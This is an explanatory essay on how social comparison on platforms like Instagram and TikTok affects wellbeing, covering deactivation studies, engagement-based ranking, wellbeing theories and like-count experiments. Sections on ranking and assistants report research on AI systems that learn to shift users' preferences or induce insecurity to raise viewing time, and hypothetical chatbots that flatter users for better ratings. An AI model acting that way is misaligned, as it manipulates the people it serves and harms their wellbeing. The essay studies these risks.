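A bigger concern is that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% wanted a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still a large share but not a majority.

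No campus left either platform. The researchers had said they would arrange this at any university where they recruited two-thirds of the students, but they never recruited that many. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of this happening at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely were no more eager to keep the platform.

A voluntary agreement to leave might not last. In the middle row of the table, about 70% of users still wanted money to leave after others had been offered money to do so. Some may enjoy being among the few who still know what is going on online. If everyone agreed to quit, each person would have a reason to go back.

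*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying among users who wished the platform didn't exist. It was the main reason for 76% of such users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. This is a reason to have the app, not to look at influencers, but if the woman at the gym opens Instagram to keep up with her friends, the ranked feed can also show her the influencer.

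### Prices that do not fit together

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, compares the trap to a party. Someone may rather go than stay at home, but like it best if the host cancels. If she stays at home, her friends may think she doesn't like them, or they may form closer relationships without her and leave her at a disadvantage. Neither can happen if there is no party. The second problem also involves comparison, since she would be worse off only relative to the people who went.

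Sunstein thinks this puzzle is easier to solve than two others about the prices people put on social media. In a nationally representative American survey, he asked some people how much they would pay to use a platform for a month and others how much they would need to be paid to give it up for a month. For Facebook users, the median answers were $5 and $99. People usually want about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, but here the ratio was about 20 to 1.

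Sunstein suggests that some users may consider Facebook a "wasting time good", which they choose to use but think worthless on reflection. Others may have said they would pay little or nothing because they resented being charged for something that had always been free. He also suggests that asking people what they would pay for Facebook makes them think of what else they could buy, while asking what they would have to be paid to give it up may not. He therefore distrusts both prices as measures of how a platform affects wellbeing.

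The other puzzle comes from the 2020 deactivation experiment. Participants had felt better during a month without Facebook, yet the median price they wanted for another month off was about $86, down only slightly from $100. They may have stuck close to their earlier answer, failed to notice a small improvement or disliked being off Facebook while others were on it. They may also have valued things a happiness questionnaire doesn't measure, such as political knowledge and contact with family. Sunstein calls these explanations speculative. If the last one is right, someone can know that Facebook makes her a little sadder and still have good reasons to use it.

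Sunstein concludes that many users would be better off if the platforms did not exist. Many of the students' answers support this, but about half of the Instagram users did not want to pay for everyone to leave.

### When looking serves the person's own aims

Looking at a painful post serves a person's aims if she gets something she wants from it and thinks it worth the drop in mood. For example, she can learn an exercise. Benign envy or the search for a goal can also serve her aims if it gets her to train. Looking out of habit usually doesn't, and neither does checking a stranger's thighs again when she learns nothing new. A preference for looking at better-off people may or may not serve her aims, depending on what she hoped to find out.

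The trap is harder to classify because using Instagram serves the woman's aims while her friends are there, yet she might still prefer that they all left. Leaving by herself would be worse for her than staying.

Suppose a woman looks at a fitness influencer's photo for ten seconds on Monday to study the influencer's grip on the bar. On Thursday she opens the app out of habit and spends ten seconds comparing her stomach with the influencer's. The viewing time is the same on both days, and she might visit the profile on either day.

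## Why engagement driven by comparison misleads an AI system about preferences

Suppose a woman looks at an influencer's photo for ten seconds on both Monday and Thursday. A ranking algorithm that learns from viewing time would respond the same way each time, by showing her more photos like it. That would probably be a mistake on Thursday, when she was only comparing her stomach with the influencer's.

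The algorithm detects a user's revealed preference (what she gives her attention to), not her reflective preference (what she would say she wanted after thinking about it). A system that uses revealed preference as a guide to reflective preference has to assume that the more attention a user gives a post, the more she values it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

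### A recipe and a photo

Suppose the time a user spends on a post is v + c, where v is the value she would endorse on reflection and c is the pull of comparison. Suppose her benefit from the post is v − 0.5c, so a unit of comparison harms her half as much as a unit of value helps her.

| Post | v | c | Viewing time (v + c) | Benefit (v − 0.5c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Influencer's photo | 2 | 6 | 8 | −1 |

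A system that ranks by viewing time puts the photo first, although she would be better off not seeing it. The 0.5 is invented, but which post is worth more to her doesn't depend much on it. Even if comparison did her no harm, the photo would be worth 2 to her and the recipe 5.

Collecting more viewing times doesn't help the system separate value from comparison. After one view, the 8 could be a fluke. After a thousand similar photos, the system would have a very precise estimate of the average, but a total of 8 could consist of 2 units of value and 6 of comparison, 8 and 0, or 0 and 8. Her benefit would be −1, 8 or −4 respectively, and the viewing times would look the same in all three cases.

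A second signal can separate the two parts, but only if it responds to them differently. Suppose the platform also asks users whether a post was worth their time, and that the answers equal av + bc. Then:

v = (answer − b × viewing time) / (a − b)

If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the photo gets an answer of 3.2, and the formula gives v = (3.2 − 1.6) / 0.8 = 2, which is correct. If a and b are equal, the answer is just a multiple of the viewing time and gives no new information. If they are nearly equal, small errors in the answer become large errors in v. With a at 1 and b at 0.9, an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 1.

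Many of the signals platforms already have may be of little use for this reason. The woman might open the influencer's profile to find a training plan or to look at more photos of stomachs, so profile visits could rise with both v and c. The system would also need the values of a and b, which it can't estimate from viewing times.

Two people can spend the same amount of time on an app even if one finds it much harder to stop. Griffiths and colleagues report that people with eating disorders found it much harder to disengage from TikTok than healthy people did, although both groups spent the same amount of time on it.

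### When longer sessions mean happier users

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform can misread its users' preferences even when it is designed only to make them happy. The error therefore doesn't require an advertising business that earns more when people stay longer. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed on a user's behalf would have the same problem if it inferred her preferences only from her behaviour.

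Their model splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and treats the preferences of system 2 as her real ones. She goes through posts one at a time. If a post appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- v̄ is the average value of a post while she still wants to be there.
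- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each post, that system 2 wants to continue.
- p is the chance that a post appeals to system 1, which the researchers call "moreishness".

If she opens the app, her average session is:

posts viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v̄ − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts she sees until system 2 would stop, and the second covers those she sees afterwards because system 1 keeps her scrolling. The table shows the effects of two changes the platform could make to the feed when v̄ is 3 and W is 1.

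| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |

Both changes double the length of a user's session, but one doubles her benefit and the other halves it. A platform that measured only session length would rate them equally good.

If the platform kept making the feed harder to stop scrolling, her sessions would grow to six posts, at which point her benefit would be zero. If they grew any longer, she would stop opening the app. Engagement would rise steadily and then collapse, which may be why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

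In this model, engagement is a good guide if no post is very moreish and all posts are worth about the same. A feed of cooking videos might meet both conditions, while a feed that mixes recipes with fitness influencers might meet neither. When moreish posts are also more valuable, making the feed somewhat more moreish could benefit the user.

The decision to open the app could be a second signal because, in the model, system 2 makes that decision. Long sessions but falling visitor numbers would suggest that the feed is moreish rather than good. But steady visits don't prove that people like what they find. Many of the students surveyed by Bursztyn and colleagues wished Instagram didn't exist but kept using it, mostly for fear of missing out.

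The model probably underestimates the harm from comparison. The only harm it includes from an unwanted post is the loss of time the user could have spent on something else, so it leaves out the possibility that the post makes her feel worse about her own body.

### Training on fast choices

If quick, automatic behaviour is a worse guide to preferences than careful choice, algorithms trained on such behaviour should make larger mistakes. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* with an unwanted influence other than comparison, people's tendency to favour their own group.

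In one experiment, 981 Americans chose films from a list of recommendations, each with a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if someone from their own group recommended it. Among those in a hurry, the difference was 3.1 points.

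The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same people. The first ranked recommendations from a person's own group 2.7 places above the rest, while the second ranked them about one place above.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less clearly. The algorithm trained on hurried choices was again more biased, with a bias of 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. But the men's own choices showed no clear bias in either condition, and the estimated bias was slightly smaller for those in a hurry. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices and can bring out a pattern too faint to see in the raw data. It can also pick up a pattern that arose by chance.

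The team also studied Facebook itself. Interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in the feeds of 662 American users, who rated posts from people by how much they wanted to see them. Posts by people of the user's own race ranked 1.2 places higher than equally wanted posts by people of other races. The team detected no such difference in "People You May Know", where users say they choose more carefully. They found a similar pattern with religion in India. The feed and "People You May Know" algorithms differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

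For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded recent likes, other reactions and comments. People of the user's own race had written 45% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 60% of the last ten they had responded to. Even likes and comments, which take more effort than looking, differed from what people said they wanted.

None of this work concerns social comparison. But people can also compare themselves with someone before deciding to, and viewing time may be especially likely to reflect those comparisons. Researchers could test this by repeating the film experiment with fitness posts and checking whether an algorithm trained on hurried scrolling ranks posts showing enviable bodies higher.

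Agan and colleagues suggest two ways to correct such errors. A platform could ask a small number of users what they want to see, learn which kinds of post get more engagement than those answers would predict, and adjust everyone's ranking to match. If photos of stomachs got eight units of viewing and poor ratings, the system could lower them without anyone defining comparison. The platform could also compare two behaviours, one more automatic than the other, and look for posts where they differ. The first method assumes that people's answers are unbiased, and the second needs an estimate of how much more automatic one behaviour is than the other.

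### Stated and revealed preferences in news feeds

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) examined the gap between what people say and what they do more directly in a study of news, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight posts and respond as they naturally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but did not engage with them any more than with unreliable ones.

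In one study, 20 participants arranged 15 posts into a feed for an imaginary person, based on values they had chosen for that feed. Their feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy theory post and then being shown many more.

The study can't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't have one. They may also have widened the gap by instructing people to act on instinct in the first task and asking about an ideal in the second. Still, that contrast resembles the one between a person scrolling at midnight and the same person filling in a survey.

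### A loop that looks like success

So far, v and c have been fixed, but the pull of comparison may grow as a user sees more enviable posts. For example, a woman sees more photos of fit influencers, feels less secure about her body and looks at the next influencer for longer. The system had predicted that such photos would hold her attention, and the new data support the prediction. Even if the platform ran a careful trial, showing more influencers to a random half of its users, it would count the longer viewing times as an improvement.

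How far this goes depends on how strongly each step responds to the last. Suppose the system shows her 10% more influencers, which makes her look at such photos 5% longer, and the system responds with another 5% more of them. If the same pattern continues, the increases are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to about 20%:

total increase = first increase / (1 − g)

Here g is the ratio of each increase to the one before, which is 0.5 in the example. If g were 1 or more, the increases would not shrink, and the feed would keep shifting until something else stopped it, such as boredom or a lack of new photos.

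*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues, without presenting new data, that loops like this help explain harm to teenagers' mental health. Fast emotional reactions such as envy are more predictable than considered judgements, so a system trained to predict behaviour will learn to provoke them. Lerman adds that people tend to watch and copy those with high status, which was once a good way to learn useful skills but now draws them to idealised bodies and lifestyles.

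The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments show that idealised pictures lower body satisfaction for at least a few minutes, and tests with automated accounts show that viewing content for longer can change what a feed shows. The evidence that insecurity increases attention is the weakest, because eye-tracking studies have not consistently found that women who dislike their bodies look longer at thin ones.

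Few studies have followed people over time to test whether social media use and problems with eating or body image reinforce each other. Griffiths and colleagues describe a nine-week study of 252 female students. Those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with TikTok videos about restrictive eating, and both disordered eating and engagement increased over time. However, the analysis did not separate changes within each student from differences between students. Another study followed 229 Belgian girls for about nine months and found no effect of TikTok use on body image or of body image on TikTok use, but it was too small to detect changes within individuals.

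The loop also limits what the system can learn about alternatives. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, explains that a system which underestimates a user's interest in a type of content will rarely show it. The user then has few chances to show interest, so the estimate stays low. If influencers crowd recipes out of the woman's feed, the system may never learn how much she would like them. Showing her more recipes for a while could correct this, and the new data might keep her feed different afterwards.

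### Systems that gain by changing preferences

In the loop, the system changes what the user looks at only as a by-product of predicting it. A system that plans further ahead could gain by changing her preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the first at −100. Once converted, he would rate each one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best plan over three or more steps is to convert him.

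The same could happen with comparison. Suppose a woman who doesn't yet compare herself with influencers looks at each of their photos for 2 units of time and at each recipe for 5. Each photo shown in place of a recipe then reduces viewing time by 3 units. If 20 photos made her self-conscious enough to raise the pull of comparison to 6, she would look at every later photo for 8 units, 3 more than for a recipe. The system would make up the lost time after another 20 photos and gain from then on. A system that maximised viewing time over a year could learn to do this from data on other users, without anyone giving it a concept of insecurity.

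A system that maximised only viewing time on the next post would show the recipe. Carroll and colleagues agree that a shorter planning horizon can reduce the incentive to influence people, but show that it can also create other such incentives.

Relying on the user's original preferences is also an incomplete answer. It would protect Bob if he started out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he already believed in them, the system would have reason to keep him believing. Similarly, a woman who joined Instagram while unhappy with her body might keep getting a feed that suited her unhappiness. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. All of them either reward questionable influence or are so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing.

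*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system may change people instead of choosing which of their preferences is right. The method would compare a user's expected preferences under the system with those she would have developed under some baseline, then cap both the total difference and the size of any single shift. Which changes count depends on the baseline. A chronological feed, an obvious choice, also shows the selected highlights of other people's lives, so preference changes caused by those highlights would not count.

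*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences. The model relies partly on people returning to their earlier views when they see less of the recommended content. If insecurity about one's body fades more slowly than an opinion, ignoring recommendations would take longer to work.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what a user must do to steer the algorithm, assuming that system 2 decides whether to engage with a post and system 1 decides for how long. If influencers' photos hold the woman's attention for 8 units of time and recipes for 5, she has to skip more than three-eighths of the photos before recipes become the better choice for the algorithm. She gives up whatever she would have got from those photos, and the reward comes later,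 so skipping is worthwhile only if she thinks far enough ahead. Users who don't think that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's goal. A small extra action, such as clicking a button to show disinterest, makes steering much easier.

The model may be too optimistic about feeds. It assumes that users decide rationally before they engage with anything, but a photo is on the screen before they can decide to skip it.

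### In defence of engagement

Engagement data have advantages over surveys. Surveys produce far less data, and people may answer in ways that make them look good. A user might say she wants news about her friends and articles about science, but be too embarrassed to admit that she enjoys looking at stomach muscles. Her viewing time would reflect that enjoyment.

Agan and colleagues considered whether their Facebook results could be explained by participants giving answers that made themselves look good. This is less likely because participants didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 the researchers asked guessed it. It would be harder to hide the purpose of a survey that asked people whether they wanted to see attractive strangers. The study also found that posts people wanted to see tended to rank higher, so Facebook's algorithm was capturing part of what they valued.

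People can also want to compare themselves with others. Fewer than half of the Facebook users who remembered a post that made them feel worse wished they hadn't seen it. Benign envy can also motivate someone to train. If the woman would endorse half of the comparison that the influencer's photo prompts, the photo has a v of 5 and a c of 3. She still looks at it for 8 units, but her benefit is 3.5 instead of −1. A system that treated all comparison as a mistake would take away comparison she wants.

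Personalised feeds can help vulnerable people too. Loughborough University researchers interviewed adults with eating disorders, some of whom found support and recovery content on the same platforms that steered them toward diet posts.

These points are good reasons not to replace engagement with surveys. But more attention still doesn't necessarily mean more value, because a wanted comparison and an unwanted one can produce the same viewing time. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check where engagement can be trusted. A platform can rely on its behavioural data if changes that lengthen sessions also make people more satisfied, but should rely on it less if satisfaction falls.

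A survey can also mislead if the feed has already changed the person answering it. After a year of fitness posts, a woman may sincerely say she wants more of them, even though a year earlier she would have been dismayed to learn how much time she would spend on them.

### Assistants and generated feeds

The same error could affect AI assistants that learn from how people use or rate them. Shirali describes a chatbot that earns money from each exchange. A student may benefit from a long conversation, but an engineer who wants a quick answer does not, so length alone is a poor measure of value. A therapy chatbot might keep people talking by affirming their feelings while delaying their progress.

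Users' ratings may be influenced by some of the same things as engagement. Suppose the woman at the gym asks an assistant to compare her progress photo with the influencer's. She may rate a flattering answer above an accurate one and come back the next day for more reassurance. Her rating and her return visit would both be positive, but neither would show that the answer helped her. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's current preferences, then encourages unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses now but would later have questioned. They argue that many methods for training language models on human feedback create similar incentives. The chatbot examples from both papers are hypothetical, and neither paper studies social comparison.

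Feeds of generated images could make the original problem worse. A ranking algorithm can choose only among existing posts, so the pull of comparison in the woman's feed depends partly on what people have posted. A system that generated images and learned from viewing time could keep varying them. If it generated an image with the same value of 2 but a pull of 10, she would look at it for 12 units of time and her benefit would be −3. It could also give the person in the image her age and starting weight, which would make a much fitter body seem like a fair standard for her own.

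## How comparison should count in judging what is good for a person

A system that could measure exactly how a comparison made someone feel would still need a standard for how much that feeling matters. Suppose Anna, an accountant, sees her friend Tom's post announcing his promotion. She feels bad about her own career for three days, then applies for a better job. Whether the post was good for her depends partly on what happens next and partly on what makes a life go well.

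Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean something broader than the questionnaire scores that psychologists call subjective wellbeing. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines wellbeing as what is good for someone in itself, which excludes things like money that are good only for what they bring. Theories of wellbeing usually fall into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

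### Anna's case under three theories

Hedonists think wellbeing consists of the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured both by how intense they are and how long they last, so Anna's three bad days are a loss in themselves. If her mood is 2 points lower on a ten-point scale, she loses 6 point-days. Suppose she has a 20% chance of getting the job, which would make her 0.1 points happier every day for a year. Her expected gain is 0.2 × 0.1 × 365 = 7.3 point-days, slightly more than she lost. But this gain counts in the post's favour only if the post caused her to apply, and not if she was going to apply the following week anyway.

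The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give anyone plugged into it whatever experiences they most enjoyed. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they have done them. A feed that hid every friend's success would resemble a mild version of the machine, since it would make Anna feel better about her career without improving it. *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a possible hedonist reply. People get more pleasure from activities they believe are worthwhile for their own sake, so hedonism itself can explain why the machine seems unappealing.

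On a desire theory, Anna's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Suppose she wants a better job and also wants not to fall behind Tom. She fell behind when his employer promoted him, whether or not she found out. Hiding the post from her would have spared her feelings, but she would still have fallen behind. The post also didn't deprive her of a better job, since she didn't have one. Her distress is bad for her only because she also wants not to feel distressed. She benefits if she gets a job she wants.

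The post may also have created Anna's desire for promotion. If she was content until she saw it, satisfying that desire may not leave her better off than before. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy for free. If wellbeing were the total of satisfied desires, starting to take the drug would improve a person's life. Some desire theorists avoid this result by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole. On this view, if Anna would rather not be someone who measures her career against her friends', her wish to catch up with Tom counts for less.

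Other desire theorists count what Anna would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Tom's post mentions his new title but not that he works most weekends. If Anna would stop wanting a job like his once she knew that, getting one would not benefit her on this view. But comparison can also supply facts that people lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no conception of the other lives he is offered. Anna may have stayed in her job for a similar reason until she saw someone with her qualifications get promoted.

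Objective list theorists think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people apart from the pleasure they give or the desires they satisfy. Anna gains knowledge of what people with her training can do, and perhaps an achievement if she gets the job. If she starts avoiding Tom, the damage to their friendship is a loss even if she feels relieved. Her bad days can count too, since most such lists can include pleasure and pain. Envy might also have value of its own. *The Value of Envy*, a joint paper by empirical and philosophical researchers, argues that envy is sometimes good for the person who feels it, apart from its effects, and sometimes bad.

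Critics call these theories elitist for implying that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. Hybrid theories avoid this by counting an item on the list only if the person enjoys or wants it. If Anna hated knowing she had fallen behind Tom, a hybrid theorist could say the knowledge did her no good.

### The case for discounting envy

Tom's other friends may feel much as Anna does. Suppose his promotion is worth 5 units of wellbeing to him, and each of 190 friends who see the post loses 0.05 units. Together they lose 9.5 units, so simply adding up the gains and losses implies that his employer should not have promoted him. It also implies that a person's good news does more harm the more friends they have.

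The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi avoided such conclusions by leaving some preferences out of the total. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, published in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (edited by Sen and Williams, 1982), he defined social welfare by what people prefer and treated a person's own wants as the ultimate test of what is good for that person. By wants he meant "true" preferences, which people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for making choices, rather than whatever preferences their behaviour reveals.

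Harsanyi excluded even some true preferences, including those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Utilitarians try to satisfy people's preferences out of goodwill toward them, and he argued that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. An envious man still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded when defining social welfare.

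The political philosopher Robert Goodin defends a wider version of this idea, which he calls laundering preferences, in a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995). He contrasts it with relying on rights. A right can stop envious colleagues from blocking Tom's promotion, but their envy still counts in the deliberation. Goodin would exclude it from the start because he thinks that officially counting a degrading wish disrespects its target, even if the wish doesn't affect the outcome.

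Goodin looks to a person's other preferences for reasons to exclude one of them, so that nobody has to impose an outside standard. If Anna wishes she didn't envy Tom, ignoring her envy respects what she wants on reflection. She might also accept a bargain in which her envy doesn't count against her friends' successes and their envy doesn't count against hers.

Neither reason covers everyone. Some people endorse their envy, perhaps because they think the other person's advantage is unfair. Under the bargain, someone whom nobody is likely to envy gives up a claim and gets little or nothing back. Goodin sees a similar problem with minorities whose tolerance the majority will never need. He thinks only moral principle can explain why a majority would accept rules protecting such minorities.

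### Why the distress may still matter

Anna's reaction may not be the kind of envy Harsanyi had in mind. If her envy is benign, then in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Envy*, she thinks it is bad that she lacks a better job, not that Tom has one, so she has no hostile preference to exclude. John Rawls, quoted by the philosopher Jordan Walters, defined envy as hostility to others' greater good even when their good takes nothing away from one's own advantages. If Anna and Tom had applied for the same post, his getting it would have prevented her from getting it, so her disappointment wouldn't be envy in this sense either.

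Suppose, though, that she does resent his promotion. Her three bad days are just as unpleasant as they would be if she had a toothache. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites for the opposite view, held that even a sadist's pleasure is bad only because sadists tend to hurt people. A hedonist can say something similar about envy. The pain counts in full, and the reason not to cancel Tom's promotion is that a society which gave in to envy would discourage people from achieving anything and so make everyone worse off. But this reply depends on those effects, so the hedonist would have no objection to giving in to envy where it did little harm, as hiding one post might.

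It also helps to separate what a person feels from what she wants for others. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, discussing Harsanyi's argument, says that social evaluation should ignore "non-affective" altruism and malice, meaning wishing others well or ill without any effect on one's own happiness. By that standard, Anna's three bad days should count, but a wish for Tom to fail should not if it doesn't affect her mood.

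Harsanyi's exclusion also concerns a different question from the original one about Anna. He was asking which preferences should shape decisions for a whole society, and a preference that should not count in those decisions can still affect how well someone's life goes. A therapist would be foolish to ignore a patient's envy. Similarly, a platform deciding whether Tom may announce his promotion could disregard his friends' resentment, but a system trying to work out what is good for Anna should record that the post hurt her. Whether it may then hide the post from her is a separate question about paternalism.

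### What happened when Norway put incomes online

Income is the best-measured case of comparison affecting wellbeing. Norway's tax records had long been public, but looking someone up took some effort until 2001, when they became easily searchable online. *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (Perez-Truglia, 2020) uses surveys from 1985 to 2013 to test whether easier access changed how happy people were at different incomes.

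Richer Norwegians were already happier than poorer ones before the records went online, so Perez-Truglia looked for a change in the happiness gap. The study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges similarly compared changes in mental health. The gap in Norway was fairly stable until 2001, then widened. It widened more among people more likely to have internet access, as expected if the online records were responsible, and no similar change occurred in Germany, where tax records stayed private. These checks make it less likely that the result reflects a general change in how much money matters to people.

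Greater income transparency increased the happiness gap between richer and poorer people by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Information about other people's incomes seems to have changed how people felt about their lives even if their own incomes stayed the same.

These percentages don't show whether Norwegians became less happy overall. Suppose the richer half of the population had been 0.40 SD happier than the poorer half. A 29% increase would widen the gap by about 0.12 SD, which could happen in several ways:

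| Who changed | Richer half | Poorer half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Only the poorer half | 0 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Only the richer half | +0.12 | 0 | +0.06 |

Anyone who discounts the envy of the poorer half should also ask whether to count the richer half's pleasure at finding themselves ahead. Neither feeling has much to do with goodwill, and excluding only the envy would make transparency look better than it was.

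Comparison may not explain the whole effect. Once neighbours and colleagues could look up a person's income, they may have treated him differently, which could affect his happiness even if he never looked up anyone else's. Some workers may have discovered that their employer paid them less than others for the same job, and anger about that is hard to dismiss as envy.

Tax records also differ from a curated feed in that they cover ordinary and low earners as well as successful ones, and people can't choose to publish only their good years. A Norwegian who felt worse after searching the records may have learned something true, whereas a social media user may feel worse because she has mistaken highlights for ordinary life.

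The harm can also depend on how people get the information. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Norway began letting people find out in 2014 who had searched for their records. This may discourage people from snooping on friends while still allowing legitimate searches. Perez-Truglia argues against treating transparency as all or nothing.

### What a model of a person's good would have to record

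A system judging whether Tom's post was good for Anna would need to account for at least how she feels now, what the post leads to, whether it makes her view of herself more accurate, and what she thinks of having seen it. The post could be good for her by some of these measures and bad by others. The table shows one possible outcome.

| Record | Anna sees the post | Anna doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
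| Mood over the next three days | Lower | Unchanged |
| Happiness a year later | Slightly higher, in a new job | Unchanged, in her old job |
| View of her own career | Right about Tom, too gloomy about everyone else | Wrongly thinks she and Tom are level |
| Her own judgement | Regrets seeing it that evening, glad a year later | Content with her job |

A system that stopped measuring after a day would record only harm. One that measured for a year would also record the new job, but it would have to estimate whether Anna would have applied without seeing the post. Her mood readings can't show that, because they don't cover what would have happened if she hadn't seen it.

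Correcting a person's beliefs about how others are doing can improve or worsen their mood. Suppose 30% of accountants Anna's age have had a promotion in the past two years. If Tom's post and others like it have led her to think the figure is 70%, correcting her would probably make her happier. If she thinks it is 10%, the truth will probably make her feel worse. In that case, a hedonist would tell her only if it led to something better later. An objective list theorist could count the knowledge itself as a gain, and a desire theorist would ask whether she wants to know.

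Harsanyi made people's wants the ultimate test of their good, which suggests settling such conflicts by Anna's own judgement. The Facebook survey found that people often don't regret seeing a post that made them feel worse. But people's judgements also depend on what they have come to expect. Sen and Williams point out that someone may fail to want a valuable thing because of inexperience or social conditioning. If Anna has spent years in a firm that rarely promotes women, she may be content partly because she has learned not to hope for promotion.

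The post could also change what Anna wants, as a year of fitness posts can. She may be glad she saw it because her new job suits what she now wants. If she had never seen it, she might have been equally glad to have a job that left her evenings free. She would approve of whichever life she ended up with, so asking her afterwards would not show which was better for her.

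## Changes to feeds meant to reduce harmful comparison

To reduce harmful comparison with fitness influencers, Instagram could hide like counts, warn users that influencers edit their photos, show fewer of those photos, or let users describe what they want to see. Hiding like counts has reduced comparison slightly, but warnings have mostly failed in tests. In one experiment, people felt less envy if they first created a post about themselves. Limiting recommendations and letting users describe their feeds in their own words might plausibly help, but there is little evidence so far that either makes people compare themselves less or feel better.

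### Hiding like counts

Like counts let people compare popularity by number, and the comparison tends to be unflattering because a user's friends usually get more likes than she does. Instagram began testing hidden counts in Canada in May 2019 and soon added six more countries, including Brazil and Japan, according to Fortune (2019). Users could still see the like counts on their own posts, but not on other people's.

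The company called this Project Daisy internally. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a Harvard discussion paper based on documents disclosed by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, reproduces the results. The table shows average answers on five-point scales from about 5,500 younger Instagram users in the seventh week.

| Question about the past week | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
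| How often they compared their likes with other people's | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much they cared about their number of likes | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easily they could see which posts were popular | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good they felt when looking at their feed | 3.52 | 3.51 |

The difference in the first row is about 0.14 SD, which would move the median person to about the 44th percentile for comparing likes. It was slightly larger than in the third week, so people did not seem to be returning to their old habits. Older users also compared likes less, but by only about half as much.

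Younger users felt no better when looking at their feeds, but the survey could easily have missed a small improvement. Even if the link between comparison and mood in the German children's diaries came entirely from comparison affecting mood, reducing comparison by 0.14 SD would improve mood by only about 0.03 SD. A survey of this size could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.08 SD or more.

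A smaller Facebook test, run only in Australia, was less encouraging. Hiding like counts did not change how often younger users compared their likes with other people's.

When Instagram hid like counts, people left about 2% fewer comments and revenue fell by about 1%, though the margin of error on the revenue figure was almost as large. In May 2021 the company let users hide the counts but left them visible by default. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that hiding them had affected how people felt much less than expected and that opinions were polarised, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*.

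The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) calls this explanation deceptive in its lawsuit against Meta. The complaint quotes internal documents in which researchers were confident that like counts caused social comparison, and found that hiding the counts reduced negative comparison more over time. The state chose these quotations to support its case, and Mosseri was defending a product decision. Both accounts still fit the survey if hiding counts made people compare likes less but changed how they felt too little for most of them to notice.

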